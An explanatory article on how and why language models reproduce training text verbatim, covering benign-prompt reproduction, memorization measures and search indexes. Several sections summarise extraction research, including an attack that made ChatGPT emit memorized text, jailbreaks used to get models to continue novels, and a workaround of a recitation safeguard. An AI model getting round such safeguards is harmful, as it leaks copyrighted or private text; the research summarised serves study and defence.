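# Non-adversarial reproduction: when language models repeat training text in answer to ordinary requests

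## What is non-adversarial reproduction, and how does it differ from extraction?

Non-adversarial reproduction occurs when a language model repeats training text word for word in answer to an ordinary request. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers train them on very large collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. Most of a chatbot's wording is new, but occasionally a long stretch of an answer matches an existing web page character for character, even though the user asked only for a tutorial, a letter or an encyclopedia entry. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*.

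One prompt read "Write a tutorial about setting up an Nginx server." Nginx is a program that delivers web pages. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, responded with a tutorial whose sample configuration file contained 1,024 consecutive characters that also appear on the web. The matching text covers the settings for encryption, logging and compression, and includes a programmer's comment about dropping an outdated encryption protocol. Few people would mind a copied configuration file, but the larger Claude 3 Opus also reproduced 1,170 characters of Wikipedia's article on black holes when asked to write an encyclopedia article on the subject.

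### What the model holds and what counts as repeating it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across billions or trillions of tokens. Pretraining stores the result in the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computations. The model at this stage is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests.

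During training, the model memorizes some of its training text. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay written for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. On this definition, memorization is a state of the model that arises during training, and a memorized passage may never appear in an answer. Nobody can read memorized text directly from the weights, so researchers usually detect memorization by getting the model to output the text.

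Non-adversarial reproduction is verbatim training text in a model's answer to a benign prompt, which Aerni and colleagues define as one that serves a realistic task and was not designed to bring out training data. Their 3,696 test prompts asked for texts such as travel posts, satire, explanations, news stories, film reviews and letters of recommendation. Because the makers of the tested chat models do not disclose their training data, the researchers searched ten terabytes of public web text instead. They also discounted words that the model could have taken from the prompt, since a model asked for an essay on a famous saying about insanity can repeat the saying without having memorized it.

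A useful language model has to be able to produce phrases like "Paris is the capital of France" and "to the best of my understanding", which appear on countless web pages. At the other extreme, attackers have extracted entire news articles and private contact details from models. Aerni and colleagues set out to study repetition between these extremes, so they counted only matching strings of at least 50 characters, or about eight or nine English words. Their main measure, the overlap rate, is the share of an answer's characters that lie in such strings.

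Matches of 50 characters include both common phrases and rarer text. "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B, is a stock phrase that any writer might come up with. A fragment by OpenAI's GPT-4o about microwaves matching a natural frequency appears on only a handful of pages. Both count as reproduction under the definition, so an answer can contain reproduced text without the model having memorized any particular source. Memorization is the obvious explanation only for long matches, such as the configuration file.

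### Extraction on purpose

Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output memorized training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which distinguishes two kinds of memorization that earlier research had measured in very different ways. A passage x is discoverably memorized if the model produces it when given the text p that precedes it in the training data, that is, if Gen(p) = x, where Gen is the model's generation routine. This test requires access to the training data. A passage x is extractably memorized if someone without that access can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x.

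Earlier measurements of memorization differed by a factor of about 100,000. Prefix tests, which give a model the true opening of a training passage, suggested that many models memorize about 1 percent of their training data. The best-known outside attack, on OpenAI's early model GPT-2, confirmed only about 0.00001 percent. Perhaps the true opening draws out far more memorized text than an outsider's guesses can. Or perhaps the old attacks also produced much more training text than was confirmed, but researchers checking outputs by hand with a search engine could not tell.

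Nasr and colleagues found that the second explanation was mostly right. They took nine open models whose training data is public, prompted them with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, and collected a billion tokens of output from each. They then searched the training data for the output using a suffix array, a sorted index that makes exact searches fast even in terabytes of text. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that threshold after checking for overlap in news articles written after the datasets were assembled. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

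Between 0.16 and 1.44 percent of the output tokens belonged to such matches, and each model produced between several hundred thousand and nearly three million different matching 50-token strings. With 500 times as much output, GPT-Neo 6B produced over 30 million. The authors also compared the two kinds of memorization on sequences that earlier researchers had tested on this model. Random prompting recovered about 35 percent of the sequences that the prefix test had found, and 618 that it had missed. The prefix test is therefore not a strict upper bound, although the authors describe it as an upper bound. They suspect it missed those sequences because it always took the most probable next token instead of sampling.

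When Nasr and colleagues adapted the random snippets to ChatGPT's chat format, only 0.02 percent of the tokens it produced fell in 50-token matches, compared with at least 0.85 percent for a presumably similar OpenAI model without the conversational training. They then found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT write like a base model, and some of what it wrote was training text. With 200 dollars' worth of queries, they obtained over 10,000 distinct examples, the longest of them more than 4,000 characters from a website's terms of service. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the work, puts the number at 27,171. The trick no longer works, but it showed that the chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

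The attack's most quoted result is that ChatGPT emitted training data at 150 times its normal rate. "Normal" is misleading because the baseline, 0.02 percent, came from an older, unsuccessful attack that used random snippets of Wikipedia. The 2023 abstract compares the new attack with ChatGPT "when behaving properly", while the 2025 version more accurately compares it with "prior attacks". Neither rate measures how much training text people receive when they make ordinary requests, such as asking for help with a web server.

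### Comparing the two

| | Extraction in the tests of Nasr and colleagues | Non-adversarial reproduction in the tests of Aerni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Training text | A piece of writing |
| Prompt | Random web snippets, or input built to break the chat behaviour | A realistic task in plain words |
| Shortest match that counts | 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters | 50 characters |
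| Rate | 0.02% of ChatGPT's tokens with the older attack, 150 times as much with the new one | 7 to 15% of characters on average, depending on the model |
| Who receives the text | Someone who is looking for it and checks it against a corpus | Someone who may take it for new writing and pass it on |

The higher rate for tutorial requests doesn't show that they bring out more training text than an attack does, because the two rates count matches of different lengths. The attack rate counts 50-token strings, which are three or four times as long as the 50-character strings counted for tutorials. Short matches, including stock phrases, are far more common than long ones. Aerni and colleagues lowered the threshold because benign prompts lead to less reproduction overall.

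The tests also measure different things. Attacks measure a model's capability, or what someone can make it reproduce, while benign prompts measure its propensity, or what it tends to reproduce without being pushed. The two can differ greatly even for a single prompt, since sampling makes the output vary from run to run. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which reports on experiments that repeat one prompt hundreds or thousands of times, a single verbatim passage of fifty tokens from a work may come with hundreds of outputs that are not verbatim. That one passage proves capability but is very little evidence of propensity. Many of the other outputs were near-verbatim, however, differing from the source only in small details. The amount of reproduced text also varies so much between models, between versions of a model and between individual works that the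 paper warns against generalizing even about one model.

### One word, two meanings

Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "regurgitation", but with different meanings. Nasr and colleagues use it for text that exactly reproduces training examples under adversarial prompting, and Aerni and colleagues chose a new term, "non-adversarial reproduction", to mark the contrast. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model regurgitates whenever it generates a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific training text, whatever the user intended. Extraction is the special case in which the user wanted that copy, and both require the model to have memorized the text. By their definitions, the Nginx tutorial is regurgitation without extraction. Many of the 50-character matches would be neither, because a stock phrase is hardly a substantial portion of any specific text.

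The choice of word implies a view about who is responsible. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft and showed that GPT-4 could continue Times articles for hundreds of words, nearly unchanged, when prompted with between one sentence and several paragraphs of the original. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by arguing that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and turned the number into letters with a suitable code, you could find today's lead article in it, so the prompt must be responsible for the copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, contains the articles it has memorized and could produce them for any user, with or without bad intentions. The experiments on ChatGPT support them on the technical point, since the attackers' prompts could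 not have supplied the 4,000 characters of terms of service that the model produced. Cooper and Grimmelmann also observe that the Times alleges regurgitation in its complaint but strategically avoids saying whether the user was trying to get a copy.

### Lyrics, titles and continuations

Intent is a fact about the user, and an output carries no trace of it. Some requests are therefore hard to place.

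Someone who asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a song has a realistic task in mind and probably isn't thinking about training data, so the prompt looks benign under Aerni and colleagues' wording. Yet the user wants an exact copy of an existing text, and if the model supplies one from memory, it counts as extraction under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. The disagreement matters in practice because a German court dealt with simple requests of this kind in GEMA v. OpenAI, a case about song lyrics. None of the fifteen kinds of task in the study by Aerni and colleagues asks for a text that already exists, so their overlap rates don't show how often a chatbot recites a song on request. It seems best to treat such requests as a separate category, since the user isn't attacking the model but does expect a copy.

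A prompt that names a book or an article can be benign or adversarial, depending on whether the user wants new writing about the work or the work itself. Aerni and colleagues named 250 well-known books in their prompts and asked for reviews, which is a benign request. In what Nasr and colleagues call targeted extraction, an attacker supplies the title of a news article in the hope that the model will fill in the rest. When the prompt is only a name, it may be impossible to tell which the user wants. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe an experiment in which researchers looking for copies gave the image generator Stable Diffusion only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and received a slightly grainy copy of a photograph from its training data. A user who typed the same name because they wanted a new portrait could have received the same photograph.

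Requests to continue a passage are the hardest to classify as adversarial or ordinary, because they are used both in prefix tests and by people writing fiction with a chatbot. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the first sentence or two of a novel, told them to continue with the original wording, and then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until they were given a jailbreak, a manipulated prompt that gets around a model's refusals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without one. Gemini returned 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Grok returned 70.3 percent. This strict measure counts only words in the right order and within near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. Gemini's longest block was 9,070 words. The Gemini run took 171 requests to continue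 and cost $2.44.

These numbers are startling for models that answered without a jailbreak, but they do not describe ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues call their work extraction and grant that some might regard it as atypical use. They picked books they expected the models to know well and, for each model, chose the generation settings that recovered the most text. With Gemini, they also worked around a safeguard against recitation. Even so, most of their experiments with books under copyright recovered 10 percent of the text or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training had ended. Most importantly, their instruction asked for the author's own words. Someone who pastes in the opening of a story and asks for a next scene is making a benign request, and we cannot tell from this experiment how often that person would receive the published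 scene. The experiment does show that, in late summer 2025, two major commercial models would start to continue a famous novel when plainly instructed to, without a jailbreak. To recover most of the book, the researchers used the developer interface and tuned its settings.

### Text from the weights and text from retrieval

A chatbot can also copy text it hasn't memorized. Many systems use retrieval, which means they fetch documents from the web or a private archive at the time of the request and place them in the model's input with the user's question. If the answer repeats a paragraph from one of those documents, the model has copied it from the input. This resembles the example of the essay on the famous saying, except that the user may never have seen the source. The result may be the same for the person who publishes the answer as if the model had memorized the text, but a word-for-word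 match from a chatbot with web search does not by itself show memorization.

*RePCS* (2025) describes a way to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's weights. The method runs the model twice on the same question, once with the passages and once without, and compares the token probabilities from the two runs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, written KL(P_rag ‖ P_para), where P_rag is the distribution with retrieval and P_para is the distribution from the weights alone. A value near zero means that the passages made almost no difference, so the answer most likely came from the weights. The value will also be low if the model has memorized the retrieved page, and this is the correct result because the model would have written much the same thing without retrieval.

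The method needs the model's token probabilities, which Ahmed and colleagues could not access in the commercial systems they tested. An outsider who finds a copied paragraph in a chatbot's answer has to use cruder tests, such as switching web search off and asking again. Because the output varies from run to run, one answer without the paragraph would not rule out the model's weights as the source of the copied text.

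## Why does a model repeat training text that nobody asked for?

A language model generates a copied passage the same way it generates a new sentence, one token at a time, without looking up stored documents. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* explains that the model's weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, and that these are strong enough to reproduce a memorized text. Whether the model reproduces the text in any one answer is a matter of probability.

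### The probability of a passage

Let y₁, …, y_ℓ be the tokens of a passage and p the text that comes before it. The probability that the model writes the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1})

Each token's probability depends on everything written so far, including the earlier part of the passage. Because these probabilities multiply, small differences between them become very large over a long passage. If the tokens of a 50-token passage have a geometric mean probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. With a mean of 0.9, the probability is about one in 200, and with a mean of 0.5, it is about one in a quadrillion.

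Sampling settings also affect how often a model repeats training text. Many services use a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the passage's next token always has a probability of 0.9 and a single rival has 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 raises the 0.9 to about 0.96, and the probability of the 50-token passage rises from 0.005 to 0.12. The effect may be smaller in practice. Aerni and colleagues ran their prompts at temperatures of 0.7 and 0 and found a negligible difference in reproduction, perhaps because many of the matching strings were short or already close to certain.

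### Entering a passage and staying in it

A benign prompt usually contains none of the passage, so the answer first has to arrive at its opening words. The chance of a copy is then a product of two factors:

P(copy) = P(the answer enters the passage) × P(it stays to the end, once inside)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 answers to some kind of request happens to include the start of a particular memorized passage, and that the model then completes the passage with a probability of 0.6. The chance of a copy is 6 in 100,000, so a single request will almost certainly not produce one, but a million answers will contain about 60. The overall chance of copying is higher, because the model has memorized many passages and an answer can include the start of any of them.

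Prefix tests supply the opening of the passage, which sets the first factor to 1, so they measure only how well the model stays in the passage. A standard licence and an obscure blog post could get the same score, even though ordinary requests lead to the licence far more often.

### How many draws it takes

The usual prefix test gives a yes or no result because it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead. In one example, Pythia 12B, an open research model with public training data, received the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, then departed from the passage because the following token was only the second most probable. With random sampling, the model produced the full 50-token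 continuation with a probability of 16.2 percent, or about once in six attempts.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes or no with two numbers. If p_z is the probability that one draw produces the passage, the probability that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p_z)ⁿ. A passage counts as extractable for a given n and a chosen threshold p if

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

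For p_z = 0.005 and even odds (p = 0.5), n is 139. The unrounded value of 0.9⁵⁰ gives 135.

| Average probability per token | Probability of a 50-token passage | Draws for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | about 48,600 |
| 0.38 | about 10⁻²¹ | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that are part of Pythia's training data. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3 percent of the passages with greedy decoding and 9.04 percent with enough random draws. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. The greedy test overstates the risk when there are few draws. With Pythia 2.8B, it took about 17 draws before 1.3 percent of the passages had at least an even chance of appearing.

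A model might produce a passage by luck in so many draws, so the researchers repeated the test with emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 draws, 0.3 percent of those emails had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron emails.

In ordinary use, the draws can come from many people who each ask once. The formula does not apply exactly, because those people write different prompts and do not begin with 50 tokens of somebody's email. But a passage that a single tester would probably miss can still reach some of a chatbot's users.

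### Repetition in the training data

A model is much more likely to repeat a passage that appears many times in its training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text without a prompt from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). They counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared in the output. The models produced strings with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as strings with one copy. If output frequency were proportional to training frequency, they would have produced them ten times as often.

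Kandpal and colleagues left this disproportion as a question for future work. A possible explanation is that a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A string of 100 characters has roughly 25 tokens, so if repetition raises the probability of each token by 32 percent, the whole string becomes about 1,000 times as likely.

Web text contains many duplicates. The two datasets in the study had already gone through a round of deduplication, yet they still contained millions of 400-character sequences with ten or more copies. Comparing strings within one model cannot prove that repetition causes the model to reproduce them, because often-copied strings might also be easier to predict for other reasons. Stronger evidence comes from a model trained on the same data without the duplicate sequences, which emitted about 20 times less training text. Doubling the number of passes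 through the whole dataset roughly tripled the amount of regenerated text.

### Model size and context

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, 2022) ran prefix tests on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They counted a passage as extractable if greedy decoding from the prefix reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Their sample deliberately included a much higher share of repeated passages than the training data, so the trends are informative but the percentages are much too high for ordinary text.

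A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that could be extracted by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so to test whether this explained the completions, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Most of the difference must therefore come from memorization. In a random sample of the training data, with 950-token prompts, the largest GPT-Neo model completed only 7 percent of the passages and the smallest 4 percent.

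Prompt length also had a large effect. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65 percent when given 450. Carlini and colleagues concluded that accidental reproduction is less likely than these tests suggest, because few users type in long excerpts from the training data. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) reports that longer prompts also drew more text out of newer open models on average, although some passages appeared only after shorter prompts. Extraction fell sharply when the researchers masked or removed random tokens in the prompt.

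But a model can also supply the context itself. Once its answer contains the first 50 tokens of a memorized passage, those tokens are part of the input for the next token, exactly as if a tester had typed them. The main obstacle to accidental copying is therefore probably producing the beginning of a passage, and the risk that the model will continue grows as the copy gets longer.

These trends hold within a family of models but don't reliably predict differences between families. Carlini and colleagues found that a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family reproduced less of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's training data only partly overlapped with GPT-Neo's, and Meta had removed duplicates from it. The researchers could not tell whether removing duplicates or the different mix of text explained the result.

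Repetition and model size lead to copying under the usual training objective, but not under every objective. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose developers inserted passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. Neither model showed memorization of these passages, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. The developers had used a "goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that the model does not learn a passage as one unbroken sequence.

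### How much is ordinary prediction

A model can copy a passage without recalling every token from memory. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this with a controlled experiment in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They continued training two copies of each partly trained Pythia model on the same data, except that one copy also received new passages at fixed intervals. The other copy served as a control, so any difference between the two must come from the added passages.

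Training on a passage once had little effect. Afterwards, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could repeat about 12 tokens of it on average, and the effect shrank when the same training step included more other text. The researchers also examined rare sequences that a finished model seemed to have memorized. More than half were templates in which the prompt already supplied the variable parts, and many others were near-copies of more common text or simple patterns such as ordered numbers.

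With repeated exposure, models from later in training memorized longer stretches of text than earlier ones. They also memorized natural text better than the same tokens in random order. The control model, which had never trained on the added passages, still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. Huang and colleagues infer that a model may store information about some tokens of a passage and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of language.

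Researchers found no single phrase that alone triggers a memorized passage. The triggering information was spread over many tokens and encoded in abstract features that many different inputs can produce. This may explain how a request in the user's own words can lead a model to repeat training text, although the detailed analysis used a model with only 160 million parameters.

The timing of memorization is less clear. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed passages from the original training data and found that Pythia 1B memorized many of them early in training. Huang and colleagues instead studied how well a model at each stage learns a new passage, so the two results are compatible.

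In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) separate memory from prediction more exactly than earlier work. They argue that a copy is evidence of memorization only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data. They tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of the old passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, it matched 0.74 percent of the old passages and only one new passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

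The same researchers measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to produce each 50-token stretch of several books, given the 50 tokens before it. For each book, they set a probability threshold for memorization using a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 percent of the book was in passages that would almost certainly appear within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7 percent if small changes are allowed. The lowest probability they counted as memorization for this book was about 10⁻²¹, as in the last row of the table above. At a thousand attempts per second, such a passage would on average take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

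Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text whose probability is too high for ordinary prediction to explain and which appears within a realistic number of attempts. The older rule required neither, because n and p could be chosen freely. More than half of the novel is memorized but can't practically be extracted, even by someone who types in the correct preceding words.

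Code is harder to classify because so much of it is standard. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6 percent of the Python functions in one dataset almost word for word after additional training on it. A reference model without that training completed 1.2 percent, which it may have predicted from context or memorized from near-identical code elsewhere. Across the programming languages and datasets in the study, the additional training accounted for near-verbatim copies of only 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the samples.

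### Why some kinds of writing lead to stored text

A licence notice, unlike a short story, has a fixed opening, and many different requests can lead to it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave base models sentences that did not occur in their training data. After a sentence in academic style, a model might continue with an open-access licence notice. The sentence neither quoted nor requested the notice, but such notices often accompany academic text in the training data.

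Once an answer starts to follow a standard text, there are few points where it can diverge. A web server's configuration file has to use the names that the server recognizes, often in a conventional order and with recommended values. Licences allow even less variation, because people copy them verbatim to preserve their legal meaning. This copying also puts the same text into the training data thousands of times. Carlini and colleagues found code and open-source licences among the passages that every GPT-Neo model had memorized, including the smallest.

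An encyclopedia entry is less rigid, but a request for one names the subject of an existing article. That article usually opens with a definition, as a new entry would. Many websites republish Wikipedia, so the article probably appears more than once in the training data. Unlike a request for a story about space, a request for an article on black holes therefore corresponds to one particular text.

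A model can copy text from a document other than the one the prompt resembles. For passages that occurred 100 times in the training data, Carlini and colleagues found that 32.6 percent of the model's outputs appeared somewhere in that data, but only 15.8 percent matched the expected continuation. Documents in a formulaic genre share many phrases, and at each shared phrase the model can switch from copying one document to copying another.

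Genre explains only part of the copying. When Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for events before the models' training cutoff as for later ones, although the style was the same.

### What instruction training may change

Most of this evidence comes from base models, but most users talk to chat models. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3 8B, a chat model built from it. They gave both models excerpts from web pages and books and counted how often each model reproduced more than half of the true continuation in the right order. The rate fell from 33.4 percent in the base model to 19.9 percent in the chat model for web pages, and from 16.0 to 1.2 percent for books. In stories, poems and speeches written by the models, the share of 11-grams (runs of eleven units of text) that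 also occur in a large training corpus fell from 17.3 to 8.7 percent.

However, the chat model still had the text memorized. When Chen and colleagues asked for the opening of a named public-domain book or poem, the base model succeeded in 26.5 percent of cases and the chat model in 28.0 percent. Instruction training seems to have made copying depend more on the request. This fits the attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues, which recovered memorized text that the chatbot did not normally produce.

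The drop in overlap for creative writing came mostly from the later stages of instruction training. After the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, the overlap was still 15.0 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent after the model was trained on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Neither stage specifically targeted copying.

Instruction training could also increase copying in some situations. It teaches a model to answer a short request with a complete tutorial, a working configuration file or a structured article, the kinds of writing where stored text is most likely to appear. A base model given the same request might continue it with more questions from a web forum. Barmina and colleagues, who tested only base models, warn that further training may strengthen or weaken the tendency. In the Tulu results, copying decreased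 for one small model on excerpts and creative writing, but the results do not cover requests for tutorials or encyclopedia entries.

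## How can reproduction be measured, and when is a match only chance?

Unlike a prefix test, an ordinary request has no expected continuation to compare the answer with. Any part of the answer might match any of billions of documents, so researchers have to search all of them. They also have to decide how long a match must be to count, and estimate how many matches would occur without memorization.

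### From an answer to an overlap rate

Aerni and colleagues began by collecting answers. Eleven of their fifteen tasks had only 20 prompts each, and for these they collected five answers per prompt. The other four tasks had between 726 and 1,000 prompts, with one answer each. The researchers threw out answers shorter than 20 characters and answers that opened with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but". They then measured each remaining answer in four steps:

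1. Starting at each token in turn, find the longest string that begins there and occurs exactly in the ten-terabyte web copy.
2. Find the longest string that this match shares with the prompt, and subtract its length from the length of the match.
3. Give every character of the answer the largest of these reduced lengths among all the matches that contain it.
4. Count the characters with a value of at least 50, and divide by the length of the answer.

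If the answer has n characters and rᵢ is the value of character i, then

overlap rate = (number of characters with rᵢ ≥ 50) / n

Suppose a 400-character answer contains one match of 62 characters and one of 38, and neither shares any text with the prompt. Only the longer match counts, so the overlap rate is 62/400, or 15.5 percent. Matches that partly repeat the prompt work out differently:

| Length of the match | Characters shared with the prompt | Length after subtraction | Characters that count |
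|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0 | 62 | 62 |
| 38 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The 70-character match does not count because only 40 characters remain after the subtraction. The 90-character match passes, and all 90 characters then count, including the 30 that the model could have taken from the prompt. The subtraction has no minimum length, so even a shared word like "about" lowers the value, which puts the real cut-off slightly above 50 characters.

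An experiment by Cooper and colleagues shows why the prompt matters. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct the opening of Wikipedia articles and told it to repeat the text. It did so exactly for 70.1 percent of articles in its training data and 70.6 percent of newer ones. Without the newer articles for comparison, someone might have mistaken the first figure for a very high rate of memorization.

Subtracting one shared string does not remove everything a model takes from the prompt, because the model can rearrange the prompt's words. Cooper and colleagues raise this objection to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which prompted models with detailed plot summaries of book passages and counted every run of five matching words. The summaries already contained the characters, events and some of the distinctive phrases. Aerni and colleagues mostly used short prompts and required longer matches, so the problem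 is probably much smaller in their study.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading all ten terabytes for every token of every answer would take far too long. A suffix array, which Nasr and colleagues also used, avoids this. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes, sorted by the alphabetical order of the suffixes.

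Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, illustrate the idea with the string "aabaca". Its suffixes in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Counting from zero, they start at positions 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the index stores only these numbers. Suffixes that begin with the same search string are next to each other in this order. The four that begin with "a" come first, so "a" occurs four times. To find such a block, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the search string belongs before or after that point, discards the other half and repeats. For a list of five trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

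Infini-gram sorts tokens instead of letters. It uses two bytes for each token and five for its entry in the sorted list, so five trillion tokens take 35 terabytes of disk space. Its developers built the index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a string in that corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever its length. A table of all five-token strings in the same corpus would take 28 terabytes and could not be used to look up anything longer.

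Measuring overlap requires finding the longest match from each position, whose length the researcher does not know in advance. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds each one with a single lookup. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) explain in *OLMoTrace* that the program searches for all the text from that position to the end of the answer. The corpus almost certainly does not contain this text, but the lookup still ends at the place in the sorted list where it would belong. The suffix with the longest match must be one of the two neighbours at that place. In the toy string, a search for "abc" ends between "abaca" and "aca". It shares its first two letters with "abaca" and only the first with "aca", so the longest match is "ab".

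OLMoTrace runs these lookups for all positions at once. For answers averaging 458 tokens, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds. It then shows only a selection of matches, favouring long ones made of rare tokens, and cuts matches at full stops and line breaks. A copied paragraph therefore appears as a series of separate sentences, and the match lengths OLMoTrace displays are not comparable with those of Aerni and colleagues.

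Barmina and colleagues built an open-source version, SimpleTrace, for searching large batches of answers. Their index of the training data for OLMo 3 32B is 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to build. SimpleTrace found the exact text of all 360 test passages, which came from three indexed corpora. Exact searching is therefore nearly a solved problem, and most of the uncertainty in the results comes from deciding what to count.

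### What the choices leave out or let in

Researchers can measure the length of a match in characters or tokens. Each family of models divides text into tokens differently, so 50 tokens can be a different amount of text for each. Counting characters allows a fair comparison between models and with human writers. However, a character threshold treats all text alike, even though 50 characters of a web address or placeholder text contain much less original expression than 50 characters of a story.

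A threshold of 50 characters, or about 12 to 17 tokens, counts stock phrases as matches, while a threshold of 50 tokens misses a distinctive sentence of 100 characters. Which error is worse depends on the purpose. To check whether test questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI used a 50-character match for GPT-4 and Meta used an eight-token match for Llama 3, according to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). A false alarm in such a check may only mean discarding a question, but it is more serious in an accusation of copying.

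A 10,000-character answer has an overlap rate of 10 percent whether it contains twenty stock phrases of 50 characters each or one copied passage of 1,000 characters. Because the average overlap rate cannot distinguish these cases, Aerni and colleagues also report the lengths of the matches. The longest match is better evidence of memorization, but it depends on the number of answers, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare long match.

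The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Aerni and colleagues gave each task within a type of writing equal weight, so their 20 prompts for encyclopedia articles count as much as 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. This keeps the forum questions from dominating the average, but the average does not reflect the mix of requests people make to a chatbot.

Another measure counts only answers that appear in full in a training document. Barmina and colleagues use it, among others, to score how prone a model is to reproducing text. On its own it can mislead, because a short, common answer such as "Thank you!" also counts as a full match.

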